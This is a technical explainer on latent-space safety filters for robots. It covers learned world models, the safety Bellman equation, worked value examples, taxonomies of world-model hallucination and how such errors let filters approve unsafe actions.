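# World-Model Hallucination and Epistemic Uncertainty in Latent-Space Safety Filters

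## What is a latent-space safety filter?

A latent-space safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. Whenever the controller proposes an action, the filter predicts where that action would lead, using a model of the world that a neural network has learned from recordings of the robot. The filter allows the action if the robot could still avoid failure afterward. Otherwise a second controller, the fallback policy, takes over and steers away from the danger. The filter works without information about the task, so it can guard a trained policy or a person steering the robot by remote control.

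A latent-space safety filter can protect a system only as well as its learned model predicts what will happen. When the model hallucinates, meaning it predicts a plausible future that the real system would not follow, the filter can allow an action that leads to an accident.

### Hazards without equations

Safety filters predate learned world models, and one classical kind uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory. An engineer specifies the system's state (say, position, heading and speed), an equation for how each action changes that state, and a failure set, which contains the states the robot must never enter. The analysis then finds every state from which the robot will end up in the failure set whatever it does. A car speeding towards a wall one metre away is in such a state, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. The method suits collision avoidance well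 because failure can be defined by the distance to the nearest obstacle.

A spill is harder. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. The cameras do not show where the sweets lie inside the bag, so the state is partly unknown. Even if it were known, somebody would still have to write equations for how the soft bag, gripper, table and loose sweets push against one another, and a formula that separates spilled from unspilled. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give another example, the game of Jenga, where a tower of wooden blocks can fall in far more ways than a set of recordings will contain.

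Anyone can see in a photograph that a tower has fallen, even though nobody can write down the dynamics of its fall. Latent safety filters therefore rely on people to label visible failures and on a learned model to supply the dynamics.

### The world model

In a world model, an encoder compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state z, a vector of numbers that represents the current situation. The latent dynamics predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The filter then works only with z. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) state in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that such a filter can therefore tell situations apart only by the information the encoder keeps.

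Much of the work on latent filters uses the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. It splits the latent state into a deterministic part, h, which is the memory of a recurrent network, and a random part, x, which is drawn from a probability distribution. According to the paper, a purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a purely random one has trouble remembering information for more than a few steps.

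At each time step, an RSSM computes the new h from the previous h, the previous x and the last action. It then predicts a distribution for the new x from h alone, before the new camera image arrives. This prediction gives the prior latent. When the image arrives, the encoder combines it with h to infer x again, which gives the posterior latent. A decoder approximately reconstructs the image from h and x.

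Training rewards the model for accurate reconstructions and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between prior and posterior, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In DreamerV3, a widely used agent described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), this penalty moves the prior towards the posterior at full weight to improve predictions, and moves the posterior towards the prior at a tenth of that weight to make the encoder's latent states easier to predict.

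After training, the model can run without a camera. It treats the prior latent as if it were the posterior, applies another action, and predicts again. Repeating this produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of latent states with no new observations. A robot can yank the bag in thousands of such rollouts without spilling any real sweets. However, no image corrects a wrong prediction along the way, and the 2018 RSSM paper already lists overconfident predictions outside the training data among the known difficulties of planning with learned models.

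The last learned component is the margin function l(z), a score that is negative when a latent state counts as a failure. In Nakamura and colleagues' filter, known in the literature as LatentSafe, it is a small classifier on top of the latent state. The training loss penalises every safe image that scores below a positive number δ and every failed image that scores above −δ. If δ were zero, a classifier that scored every image zero would incur no penalty.

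Labeling failures for the filter takes little time. For the Skittles task, the researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random motion, 150 in which the arm grasped the bag without a spill, and 150 in which sweets fell out. The lead author then spent about two and a half hours finding the frame in each trajectory from which the failure was visible.

### The safety value

The margin l shows a failure only after it has happened. To act while failure can still be avoided, a filter uses the safety value V(z), which is the worst margin the robot will meet from z onward if it acts as safely as it can. *When World Models Lie* (2026) writes V as the supremum over policies of the infimum over time of l. A negative V means that no policy avoids failure.

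Nobody has to search through all futures to find it, because the value of a state follows from the values of its successors. The worst moment from z onward is either the present one or the worst moment of the best continuation:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of V(z') }

Here a is an action and z' the latent state to which it leads. As it stands, the equation has a defect. Take a failed state with margin −0.5 in which the system stays for ever. The equation then reads V = min{−0.5, V}, and −0.5 satisfies it, but so do −3 and −100. A learning algorithm that repeatedly applies the equation has no single answer to settle on. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, found a remedy in discounting, and Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, carried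 it over to reinforcement learning, the family of methods that learn behaviour by trial and error. The discounted safety Bellman equation is

V(z) = (1−γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of V(z') }

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to read γ: it is the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1−γ everything stops now and only the present margin counts. With probability γ the future counts as well. The equation now has exactly one solution, and repeated application converges to it (mathematicians call such an update a contraction). For the stuck state above, the solution is −0.5.

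Ordinary reinforcement learning instead maximises a discounted sum of rewards, so later gains can offset an earlier disaster. Suppose that a robot passes through three situations with margins 0.8, −0.5 and 0.8, and then stays in the last one. With γ = 0.9 and the margins taken as rewards, the discounted sum is about 6.8, a high score even though the robot knocked over the tower in the second situation. The safety value of the first situation is −0.37, because the minimum in the equation keeps the worst moment and later gains cannot offset it.

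A chain of three states shows how the warning travels backwards. State A has margin 0.8 and leads to B, B has margin 0.3 and leads to C, and C has margin −0.5 and leads only to itself. No state offers a choice of actions, and γ is again 0.9. Starting from the end:

- V(C) = 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.5
- V(B) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × min{0.3, −0.5} = 0.03 − 0.45 = −0.42
- V(A) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × min{0.8, −0.42} = 0.08 − 0.378 = −0.298

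State A is safe by its own margin, but failure is already unavoidable. In the Skittles task, A would be the instant after the arm has jerked up the closed end of the bag, when every sweet is still inside but a spill can no longer be prevented.

In this chain, discounting also makes states that lead to failure look safer than they are. The true worst margin ahead of A is −0.5, but V(A) is only −0.298, because each step back mixes in a little of the current state's margin. If a long run of states with margin 0.8 led to C, the value n steps before C would be 0.8 − 1.3γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive five or more steps before C, even though failure is still certain there. Hsu and colleagues note that their discounted equation for problems in which the robot must also reach a goal is always conservative, but that the safety-only version lacks this guarantee. A γ close to 1 keeps the error small.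 Nakamura and colleagues used 0.9999. In this example, the value would then be positive only in states more than about 4,850 steps before the failure, which is over five minutes at their robot's 15 decisions per second.

Exact solutions to the equation are possible only for small systems. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of classical grid methods at about five continuous state variables, and Fisac and colleagues reached 18 in simulation with reinforcement learning. The latent state in LatentSafe's simplest experiment has 544 dimensions, so LatentSafe approximates V with a neural network trained on imagined rollouts. The same training produces the fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest predicted safety value. *AnySafe* (2025) defines a latent safety filter as this pair of a safety value function and a policy that preserves safety.

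At run time, the filter predicts the latent state z' that the proposed action would lead to one step ahead, and compares V(z') with a threshold. The robot executes the proposed action if V(z') is above the threshold and the fallback action otherwise. In theory the threshold could be zero, but engineers usually want a margin for numerical error and delay. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in their simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on the real arm.

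Adding one state before the chain illustrates the rule. From this state, the robot can go either to A or to a state D with margin 0.6, where it can remain. A has the larger margin, 0.8, but the filter compares −0.298 for A with 0.6 for D, so it rejects the move to A and the fallback policy goes to D. Mootz and colleagues divide existing latent filters into those that switch to a backup policy, as this one does, and those that correct the proposed action smoothly.

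### LatentSafe's first results

The researchers first tested LatentSafe on a Dubins car, a textbook vehicle model that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. This problem has only three state variables, so a grid method can compute the true safety value, which gives a standard to measure the filter against. The researchers trained an RSSM on 2,000 trajectories of random steering, each recorded as a series of small images and the car's heading. They compared the resulting filter with a privileged one, which learned its safety value by the same method but from the true position, dynamics and failure set.

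The image-based filter, LatentSafe, and the privileged filter had nearly equal F1 scores (0.984 and 0.987), which balance missed cases against false alarms. LatentSafe made fewer dangerous errors, wrongly classifying 0.3% of all states as safe compared with the privileged filter's 1.1%, but it wrongly classified more states as unsafe (2.1% compared with 0.8%). Its fallback policy did slightly worse, avoiding the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which a perfect controller would avoid it, compared with 246 for the privileged policy.

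These figures come from a world model that has seen every action many times. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the training data, the filter began to class states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. That gap in the data made the filter too cautious, which is harmless, but a different gap can make it overestimate safety. This happens with the Dubins car that Seo and colleagues describe, whose world model has never seen one of the hazards.

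In the second task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In one recorded failure, the red blocks had fallen by step 28. The margin function flagged only that last observation, but the safety value had already turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues then ran a DreamerV3 policy from 50 starting positions, without a filter and with each of two filters. The comparison filter, SQRL, used the same world model and failure classifier but learned to estimate the risk of a violation instead of the worst margin. An incompletion is an episode that ends with neither failure nor success.

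| Controller | Success | Red block toppled | Incompletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With LatentSafe | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter SQRL filter shows how a filter can look safe because the robot hardly does anything. LatentSafe avoided this problem, at least in this experiment. Still, one in five of its runs ended with a toppled block, and it improved on the unfiltered policy by eight runs out of 50.

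On the real arm, the researchers replaced the RSSM with DINO-WM, a world model that takes its encoder from DINOv2, a large pre-trained image network, and learns only the dynamics. To get a policy with a reliable flaw, they trained it on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed. With the seal removed, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, a reduction of 63.6%, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one without it, so the filter did not interfere with it. The samples are small and include only runs in which the arm grasped the bag.

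Nakamura and colleagues then tested the same filter, which had been trained only on red Skittles bags on a wooden table, in unfamiliar conditions. No sweets spilled when they used green bags, purple bags or a black tablecloth. The filter failed with M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and papery. Both the classic and peanut varieties spilled, although the filter had begun to intervene before the classic spill. They suspect that the encoder maps all these bags to similar latent states because they look alike, while the dynamics model has learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They did not test this hypothesis separately. They also say that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, and that errors in the model, the classifier and the learned value leave the method without formal assurances.

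### Terms for what a model does not know

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it is unlike the model's training data, as the M&M's bags were here. A purple Skittles bag is also OOD in colour, but the filter still worked on it, so an unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong prediction.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. For example, a few hundred recordings of M&M's bags would presumably have taught the model how they fold.

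Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or from hidden state, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. In an example from Seo and Bajcsy (2026), *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may land the egg properly or flip it over, depending on the egg's mass and how much oil is on the spatula, neither of which the camera shows. An RSSM can represent both outcomes, but LatentSafe's equation averages V(z') over them. If an action leads to a value of 0.6 nine times in ten and to −0.5 otherwise, the average is 0.49, which hides the bad outcome. Seo and Bajcsy instead trained a filter against the worst plausible outcome, and in their tests on a real arm the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

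An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where training data are plentiful but may disagree where there are none. Their disagreement therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty, as long as the calculation separates it from the randomness in outcomes that each model predicts.

To use an estimate of this sort, someone has to choose how large is too large. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from held-out data so that the error rate stays below a chosen level. Mootz and colleagues describe a version for filters that score each action and refuse high scores. With 99 held-out unsafe actions and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of their scores. The bound holds on average over calibration sets and new cases if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it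 could have been any one of them. A bag of M&M's, for example, is not exchangeable with bags of Skittles.

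## How does a world model come to imagine safety that is not there?

Seo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Dubins car that must avoid two areas, a grey circle and a purple rectangle. Their world model learned from images of the map and steering commands, but the car never entered the rectangle in the recordings. When the model imagined a drive into the rectangle, the imagined car jumped out of it into a safe part of the map.

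A neural network gives an output for any input, however unusual, and this one had learned to output latent states like those in its recordings. No recording showed a car inside the rectangle, so the model predicted a state with the car somewhere the recordings did show cars. The margin function correctly scored that state as safe, so the only error was in the predicted transition.

For this reason, checking only the predicted state may not reveal a problem. In another experiment with the car, Seo and colleagues left the whole failure region out of the training data and built filters that treated improbable inputs as failures. A filter that evaluated only the latent state detected 56% of the unsafe states, while one that evaluated both the latent state and the action detected 87%.

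### Wrong predictions and impossible ones

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a predicted next state outside R(z, a), the set of states that the real system can reach from z in one step after action a. Being outside this set means that the state has a negligible probability under the true dynamics. The definition does not depend on the size of the error.

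The fried egg example shows how hallucination differs from an ordinary error. Suppose a model predicts that the egg will land properly, but it flips over. The model was wrong, but it did not hallucinate, because both outcomes were possible. A model that predicts the average of the two outcomes, an egg standing on its edge, does hallucinate, even if its average error is smaller.

Alrasheed and colleagues separate two types of hallucination. In type S, no action could lead to the predicted state, as when a wall dissolves or an object appears from nowhere. The jumping car is type S, since no steering command moves a car across the map in one step. In type A, the predicted state is reachable, but only by a different action from the one taken. For example, the model predicts a left turn after a command to turn right. Type A can be just as dangerous in a filter, though it looks milder. If the model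 predicts the outcome of a harmless action when given a harmful one, the filter approves the harmful action.

A second scheme sorts hallucinations by where they arise. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, start from the three parts of a model that produces video: the encoder, the dynamics and the decoder. Any of them can fail on unfamiliar input and pass its error on. Hansen and Wang describe three kinds of failure:

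- In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the current scene before any prediction. For example, they may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- In an action-marginalized hallucination, the model predicts nearly the same future whatever the action.
- In a scene-diverging hallucination, something physically implausible happens during the rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

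The two schemes partly overlap. A model that ignores actions will make type A errors, and the jumping ball is a type S error. *MEND* takes the encoder's output as given and evaluates only what follows from it, so it has no counterpart to perceptual hallucination. LatentSafe computes its safety values without decoding anything, so a bad decoder cannot make those values wrong at run time, but a bad encoding or a false transition can.

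A model that ignores actions is perhaps the hardest of Hansen and Wang's three kinds to notice by eye, because its videos look fine. A filter depends on how the model ranks candidate actions, and *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, makes the general point that a model may get this ranking wrong even when it fits the average next observation.

### Warning signs inside the model

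Hansen and Wang hypothesize that hallucination concentrates where training data are sparse. To test this, they assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks and trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of those tasks. The model largely follows Dreamer 4, a later member of the Dreamer family. They then computed three warning signals that require neither labels nor an extra network.

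The round-trip residual is the distance between a predicted latent state and the state obtained by decoding it into an image and encoding that image again. This model refines each prediction over several steps, and flow instability measures how much the estimate still changes in the later ones. Inter-seed variance measures how much the prediction varies when it is repeated with different random noise. Fast-moving scenes inflate all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion.

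On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the rollout, so higher signals tended to accompany worse predicted video. Hansen and Wang measured quality as the gain in image similarity over a trivial forecast that repeats the last frame. They also tested whether the signals could detect two kinds of failure. They counted actions as ignored if shuffling them between sequences raised the prediction error by no more than 10%, and a scene as divergent if the rollout was no better than the repeated frame. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a failed case receives a higher score than a sound one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

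| Signal | Actions ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

The left column is good evidence for the signals, but the right column is weaker than it looks, because the amount of motion alone does almost as well and beats the round-trip residual. The label may explain this, since a repeated frame is hard to beat when little in the scene moves. Hansen and Wang also aggregate these scores by task, so the table mainly shows which tasks the model gets wrong, whereas a safety filter needs a warning about a particular action at a particular moment.

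Hansen and Wang's repair experiments support the hypothesis about thin data. The 20 best-represented tasks supplied 26% of all training frames, and the 20 least represented only 0.7%. When they continued training with equal sampling across tasks, rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels on average. Equal sampling did not help on ten tasks that the model had never seen, because there was no data on them to rebalance, and rollouts stayed about 12.5 decibels worse than the repeated frame. Fifty new recordings per task turned that deficit into a gain of 3 decibels.

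Hansen and Wang chose the new recordings by using the round-trip residual to send the simulated agent where the model was most likely to be wrong. This does no harm in a simulator. On a real arm, the same strategy would topple towers and spill sweets, and the data are missing because people avoid such accidents.

### Detecting and correcting a single false step

*MEND* leaves the world model unchanged and adds a second network. Alrasheed and colleagues used DINO-WM, the type of model Nakamura and colleagues used on their real arm, in two simulated navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. The second network learns only from real transitions. In training, it receives the current latent state and a real next state with random noise added, and learns which way to move the noisy state to make it more plausible. Its output, s, estimates the gradient of the log-probability of the next state.

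This arrow has three uses when computed at a prediction ẑ. Its squared length, ‖s(ẑ | z)‖², indicates how far the prediction lies from the states reachable from z. The latent state has 196 parts, each describing one image patch, so the arrow's length within each part shows where the error is. Taking a short step along the arrow, to ẑ + σ²s, where σ is the noise level, corrects the prediction.

Detection reached an AUROC of 0.801 on Wall and 0.691 on PointMaze, compared with 0.648 and 0.631 for a simple Gaussian model of valid states. Localisation scored 0.712 on Wall and 0.874 on PointMaze, where guessing would score 0.50. Correction improved nearly every prediction but only slightly, reducing latent error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze.

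These figures only approximate the paper's definition of hallucination, because nobody can observe the reachable set directly. Alrasheed and colleagues instead sorted predictions by error and labelled the worse half as incorrect. They justify this on the grounds that both tasks are deterministic, so only one next state is possible. But this method always counts half of all predictions as hallucinations, including some that may be only slightly off.

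The results are least encouraging for type A. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried a detector that reconstructs the action from the predicted change and compares it with the action taken. Its AUROC was 0.490, no better than guessing. They explain that the world model takes the action as an input, so even its false predictions usually look consistent with that action.

Correction is also limited, because the arrow points to a nearby plausible state, which may not be the true one. If the error has moved the prediction from one valid state to another, the arrow will not correct it. Alrasheed and colleagues present correction as a feasibility result and have not tested whether it helps a controller.

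### How one false transition spreads

The earlier chain, in which A leads to B and B to the failed state C, can show how a hallucination changes the safety value. With correct dynamics, V(A) was −0.298. Suppose the margins and γ stay the same, but the world model makes one mistake and predicts that B leads to D, the safe state with margin 0.6, instead of C.

- V(D) = 0.6
- V(B) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × min{0.3, 0.6} = 0.30
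- V(A) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × min{0.8, 0.30} = 0.35

Every margin is still correct, and so is the predicted step from A to B, but the value of A has changed from negative to positive. If a controller now proposes going to A, the filter allows the action, even with the threshold of 0.3 from the Skittles task, and failure is then certain. With a threshold of zero, the filter does not intervene at A or at B, and the camera image of C is the first indication of a problem.

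The false transition affects even states before A, because it removes the warning about C from every state whose only route runs through B. Wrong predictions can also compound over a long rollout, but in this example one is enough to remove the warning.

### Why the maximum finds the errors

The states in the chain offered no choice of action. When there is a choice, the safety value takes the maximum over all actions, which makes false predictions of safety more likely. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, all of which lead to failure, and the model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly predicting a safe outcome for each. The chance that at least one action looks safe is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the maximum selects that action. Real errors are not independent, since similar actions tend to produce similar mistakes, but searching over more actions still gives more chances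 of finding an error.

Wrongly predicting failure does less harm than wrongly predicting safety. If the model makes this error for one of several safe actions, the maximum over actions comes from another safe one. The filter becomes too cautious only where no other action is safe, as with LatentSafe's missing right turns.

The fallback policy has the same weakness, because it picks the action with the highest predicted value. If state B also has a second action that leads to a safe state E with margin 0.2, where the robot can stay, the true value of B becomes 0.21 and an accident is avoidable. But the model still predicts that the first action leads to D, with a value of 0.6. Because 0.6 is higher than 0.2, the fallback policy picks the first action, which actually takes the robot to C. Seo and colleagues saw this kind of mistake in a simulated task with stacked blocks, where LatentSafe overestimated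 the safety of unfamiliar actions and proposed unsafe ones.

An optimiser favours the candidates with the most optimistic predictions. Wang and colleagues distinguish this selection effect from merely running into an unfamiliar situation. The clearest measurements come from planners, which search for actions that reach a goal. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) examined the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted outcomes, samples new ones around them, and repeats. In one experiment, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the model's confidence in the plan kept growing. Checking each plan against its own prediction raised the success rate to 0.76 without retraining the model. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that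 an earlier plan had solved.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found a hallucination that a planner had learned to exploit. When a simulated arm closed its gripper beside a cube, the world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search could not have solved this, because the plan already scored highly under the model's predictions. The solution was to run the planner in the real simulator, collect its failures and retrain both the model and the planner on them. On the harder tasks, this raised the score from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

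A stronger optimiser does not always exploit the model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared a planner that follows gradients through the model with planners that sample actions. All of them overestimated reward, by about 2 units at the shortest horizon, and the paper found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. Part of this overestimate comes from how the value function was trained, and because all the planners optimise, the comparison cannot show how much optimisation itself contributes. None of these three works tested a safety filter, but taking the maximum in a filter selects in the same way.

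### Why known hazards slip through too

A filter can miss a hazard even when that hazard is in its training data. In the chain, C is a known failure, and the margin function correctly scores it at −0.5. But that score never enters the calculation because the imagined path goes from B to D.

The same can happen with the grey circle, which the training data do cover. If the car is so close to the circle that it can avoid it only by driving into the purple rectangle, it will fail either way. But the model predicts that a car entering the rectangle will reappear somewhere safe, so the filter gives the car's position a positive value and may let the car get that close to the circle. Seo and colleagues state that such optimistic predictions make latent filters miss known failures as well as unseen ones.

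They also tested LatentSafe on a round obstacle like the one in its first experiment, but trained it on 1,000 expert trajectories that never entered an unsafe state and 50 random ones that sometimes did. The experts had used safe fallback actions near the boundary, so the data contained few examples of what other actions do there. LatentSafe overconfidently classified unsafe states as safe, an error it had rarely made when trained on random steering. A filter can therefore be trained on examples of a hazard and still lack the data near the hazard's boundary that it needs to avoid it.

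### What an alarm leaves unsolved

One response is to monitor the model's uncertainty and sound an alarm when it rises. Ward, Ho and colleagues built such a monitor for a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, 2026). A technician steered the robot from more than 7,000 miles away, and the main type of failure was a dropped cable.

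Ward and colleagues trained their world model only on successful runs. The model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the next latent state, and the average standard deviation is the uncertainty score. The monitor smooths this score over time and flags a run if the highest smoothed value exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction, using other successful runs.

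Ward and colleagues tested the monitor on nine failed and seven successful runs. Averaged over 32 splits of the data, it flagged 95.1% of the failures and passed 87.9% of the successes, for a weighted accuracy of 92.0%. The next-best method from the literature flagged 91.3% of the failures and had about 20 times as many trainable parameters. The estimates are rough because there were so few runs, and accuracy on the successful runs had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that their data do not fully meet the conditions for conformal prediction and that a harmless change, such as a new background colour, could set off the alarm.

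The detection rate does not show how many alarms came in time, because a run counts as detected if the score is too high at any moment. In one failed run that Ward and colleagues describe, uncertainty rose quickly before the accident, while the robot was pulling at a cable that was already plugged in. It returned to normal after the cable had fallen out of view, so an operator who looked at the monitor only then would have seen nothing unusual.

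Even with an early alarm, the robot would have had no clearly safe option. Letting go of the cable would be the accident the alarm was meant to prevent, pulling harder might damage something, and stopping would leave the cable under strain. The monitor produces one number for the present moment and does not compare these options. Seo and colleagues write that detection alone leaves robots "*aware* of their uncertainty yet unable to *act* appropriately". Wang and colleagues add that a correct alarm can come after the last point at which the backup controller could have recovered, as an alarm at B would in the original chain.

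Ward and colleagues leave correction to future work and suggest searching for actions that minimise the model's uncertainty. In their results, however, uncertainty was lowest when the robot held no cable, so such a search might favour letting go of the cable. To choose well, a controller has to look ahead for actions that avoid both known failures and unreliable predictions, which is why Seo and colleagues made uncertainty part of the safety value in UNISafe.

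## What happens to errors over a long imagined rollout?

In the chain from A to C, one badly wrong transition was enough to turn a safety value positive. Most errors in a world model are much smaller, but each slightly wrong latent state becomes the input for the next prediction. In an RSSM, the rollout can go back to looking normal while it moves further from the truth, even though people usually expect such errors to add up until the rollout is visibly wrong.

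### The textbook bound

Suppose that a world model and the real system start from the same latent state and receive the same fixed sequence of actions. Let d_k be the distance between the imagined and the true latent state after k steps. The bound needs two assumptions:

- The model's error in a single step is never larger than e.
- The true dynamics stretch distances by at most a factor L. Two states that are a distance d apart are at most L × d apart after the same action. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.

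The gap after the next step then has two parts. The model adds a new error of at most e, and the dynamics stretch the existing gap to at most L × d_k:

d_{k+1} ≤ e + L d_k

Since d_0 is zero, d_1 is at most e, d_2 at most e + Le, and d_3 at most e + Le + L²e. After k steps,

d_k ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^{k−1}) = e(L^k − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is 1, the sum is k × e. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the bound in this form. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same question for random dynamics, measuring distances between probability distributions instead of between states. The table gives the bound for e = 0.01.

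| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

At L = 0.9, old errors shrink as new ones are added, and the total never exceeds 0.1. At L = 1.1, the total can grow to more than a thousand times the one-step error in 50 steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the dynamics are contractive (L below 1). Hazards often lie where the dynamics are not contractive. For example, when a Jenga tower is about to tip, a slightly harder push can make it fall.

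The actual error may be smaller than the bound, and the bound holds only if e covers every state and action the rollout visits. An engineer can estimate e from held-out recordings, but that estimate does not apply to situations missing from the recordings. The imagined Dubins car's jump out of the purple rectangle was a one-step error that no test on familiar data would have predicted. The bound therefore describes how small errors accumulate but does not protect against hallucination.

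### Why looking one step ahead does not help

The safety Bellman equation looks only one step ahead, but a filter that uses it still faces the problem of long rollouts. The value V(z') on the equation's right-hand side is itself an estimate, computed during training from the value of the state after z', and so on. Reinforcement learning researchers call this bootstrapping. The value of z therefore depends on a long path through the learned dynamics, even if nobody runs that path as a single rollout.

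The discount factor γ determines how long this path is. If γ is the probability that the episode continues at each step, the expected number of steps before it stops is 1/(1−γ), which is about seven for γ = 0.85 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. Seo and colleagues used 0.9999 throughout for the Dubins car, and raised γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training for their robot arms.

A low γ limits the effect of the model's errors, but it also hides real failures. In the earlier example of a long run of safe-looking states that ends in a failure, a γ of 0.85 leaves the value still positive just three steps before the failure. Raising γ lets a predicted failure affect the values of earlier states, but it also lets false predictions of safety affect them.

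The equation alone gives only a weak bound on the error in V when γ is high. Suppose the true safety value changes by at most M per unit of latent distance. A one-step error of e then changes the right-hand side of the equation by at most γMe. The resulting error in V feeds back into the equation with weight γ, so the total error in V is at most γMe/(1−γ). For M = 1 and e = 0.01, this bound is about 0.06 at γ = 0.85, but 100 at γ = 0.9999, far more than any margin in the examples so far. The actual error will usually be much smaller, because the minimum depends on the single worst moment instead of adding up errors from every step.

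Rollout errors can also affect the values a filter learns. In UNISafe, each training rollout starts from a real observation and then continues on prior latents alone, for up to 20 steps with the car and up to 30 with the arms. The learning algorithm stores these imagined transitions and trains on samples of them, so most of the states it learns values for are predictions based on earlier predictions. If real accidents lead to one part of the latent space and the imagined rollouts drift to another, the network gets little training on the states the robot will actually meet.

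At run time, each new camera image corrects the latent state, so errors no longer build up in it, but the value function still contains the errors from training.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

It would help if the ensemble disagreed more as errors accumulated. This does happen in models of physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds, and designers of latent models have often assumed that it happens in theirs. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., Reinforcement Learning Conference 2026) tests this assumption for the RSSM and names UNISafe among the methods that rely on it.

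The experiments used four simulated tasks in which an agent learns from images: swinging up a pole on a cart, running with a cheetah-like body, hopping on one leg, and running on two. For each task, Dreamer agents trained for a million environment steps with five random seeds. The experiments tested the standard RSSM and a version whose random part consists of discrete categories, as in DreamerV3. An ensemble of five small networks learned to predict the next latent state, and their disagreement served as the measure of uncertainty. UNISafe also uses five such networks for its arm tasks.

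Berger and colleagues then ran the trained agents from 1,000 random initial states per training run. They chose the ten states with the lowest disagreement along these rollouts as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each start.

To measure the true error, they trained an additional decoder that estimates the body's physical positions from the latent state, and checked that it hardly affected the agents' performance. They then replayed each rollout's actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted positions were from the simulated ones.

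For comparison, they ran rollouts in which a new image corrected the latent state before every prediction, so each prediction covered only one step. These rollouts stayed accurate from familiar starts, but from unfamiliar starts the error was large at first and fell as images arrived.

In the purely imagined rollouts, the error accumulated from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement did not rise with it. Disagreement stayed low and flat from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it was high at first but soon fell to the same level, even though the predicted positions were still wrong. Both versions of the RSSM behaved this way.

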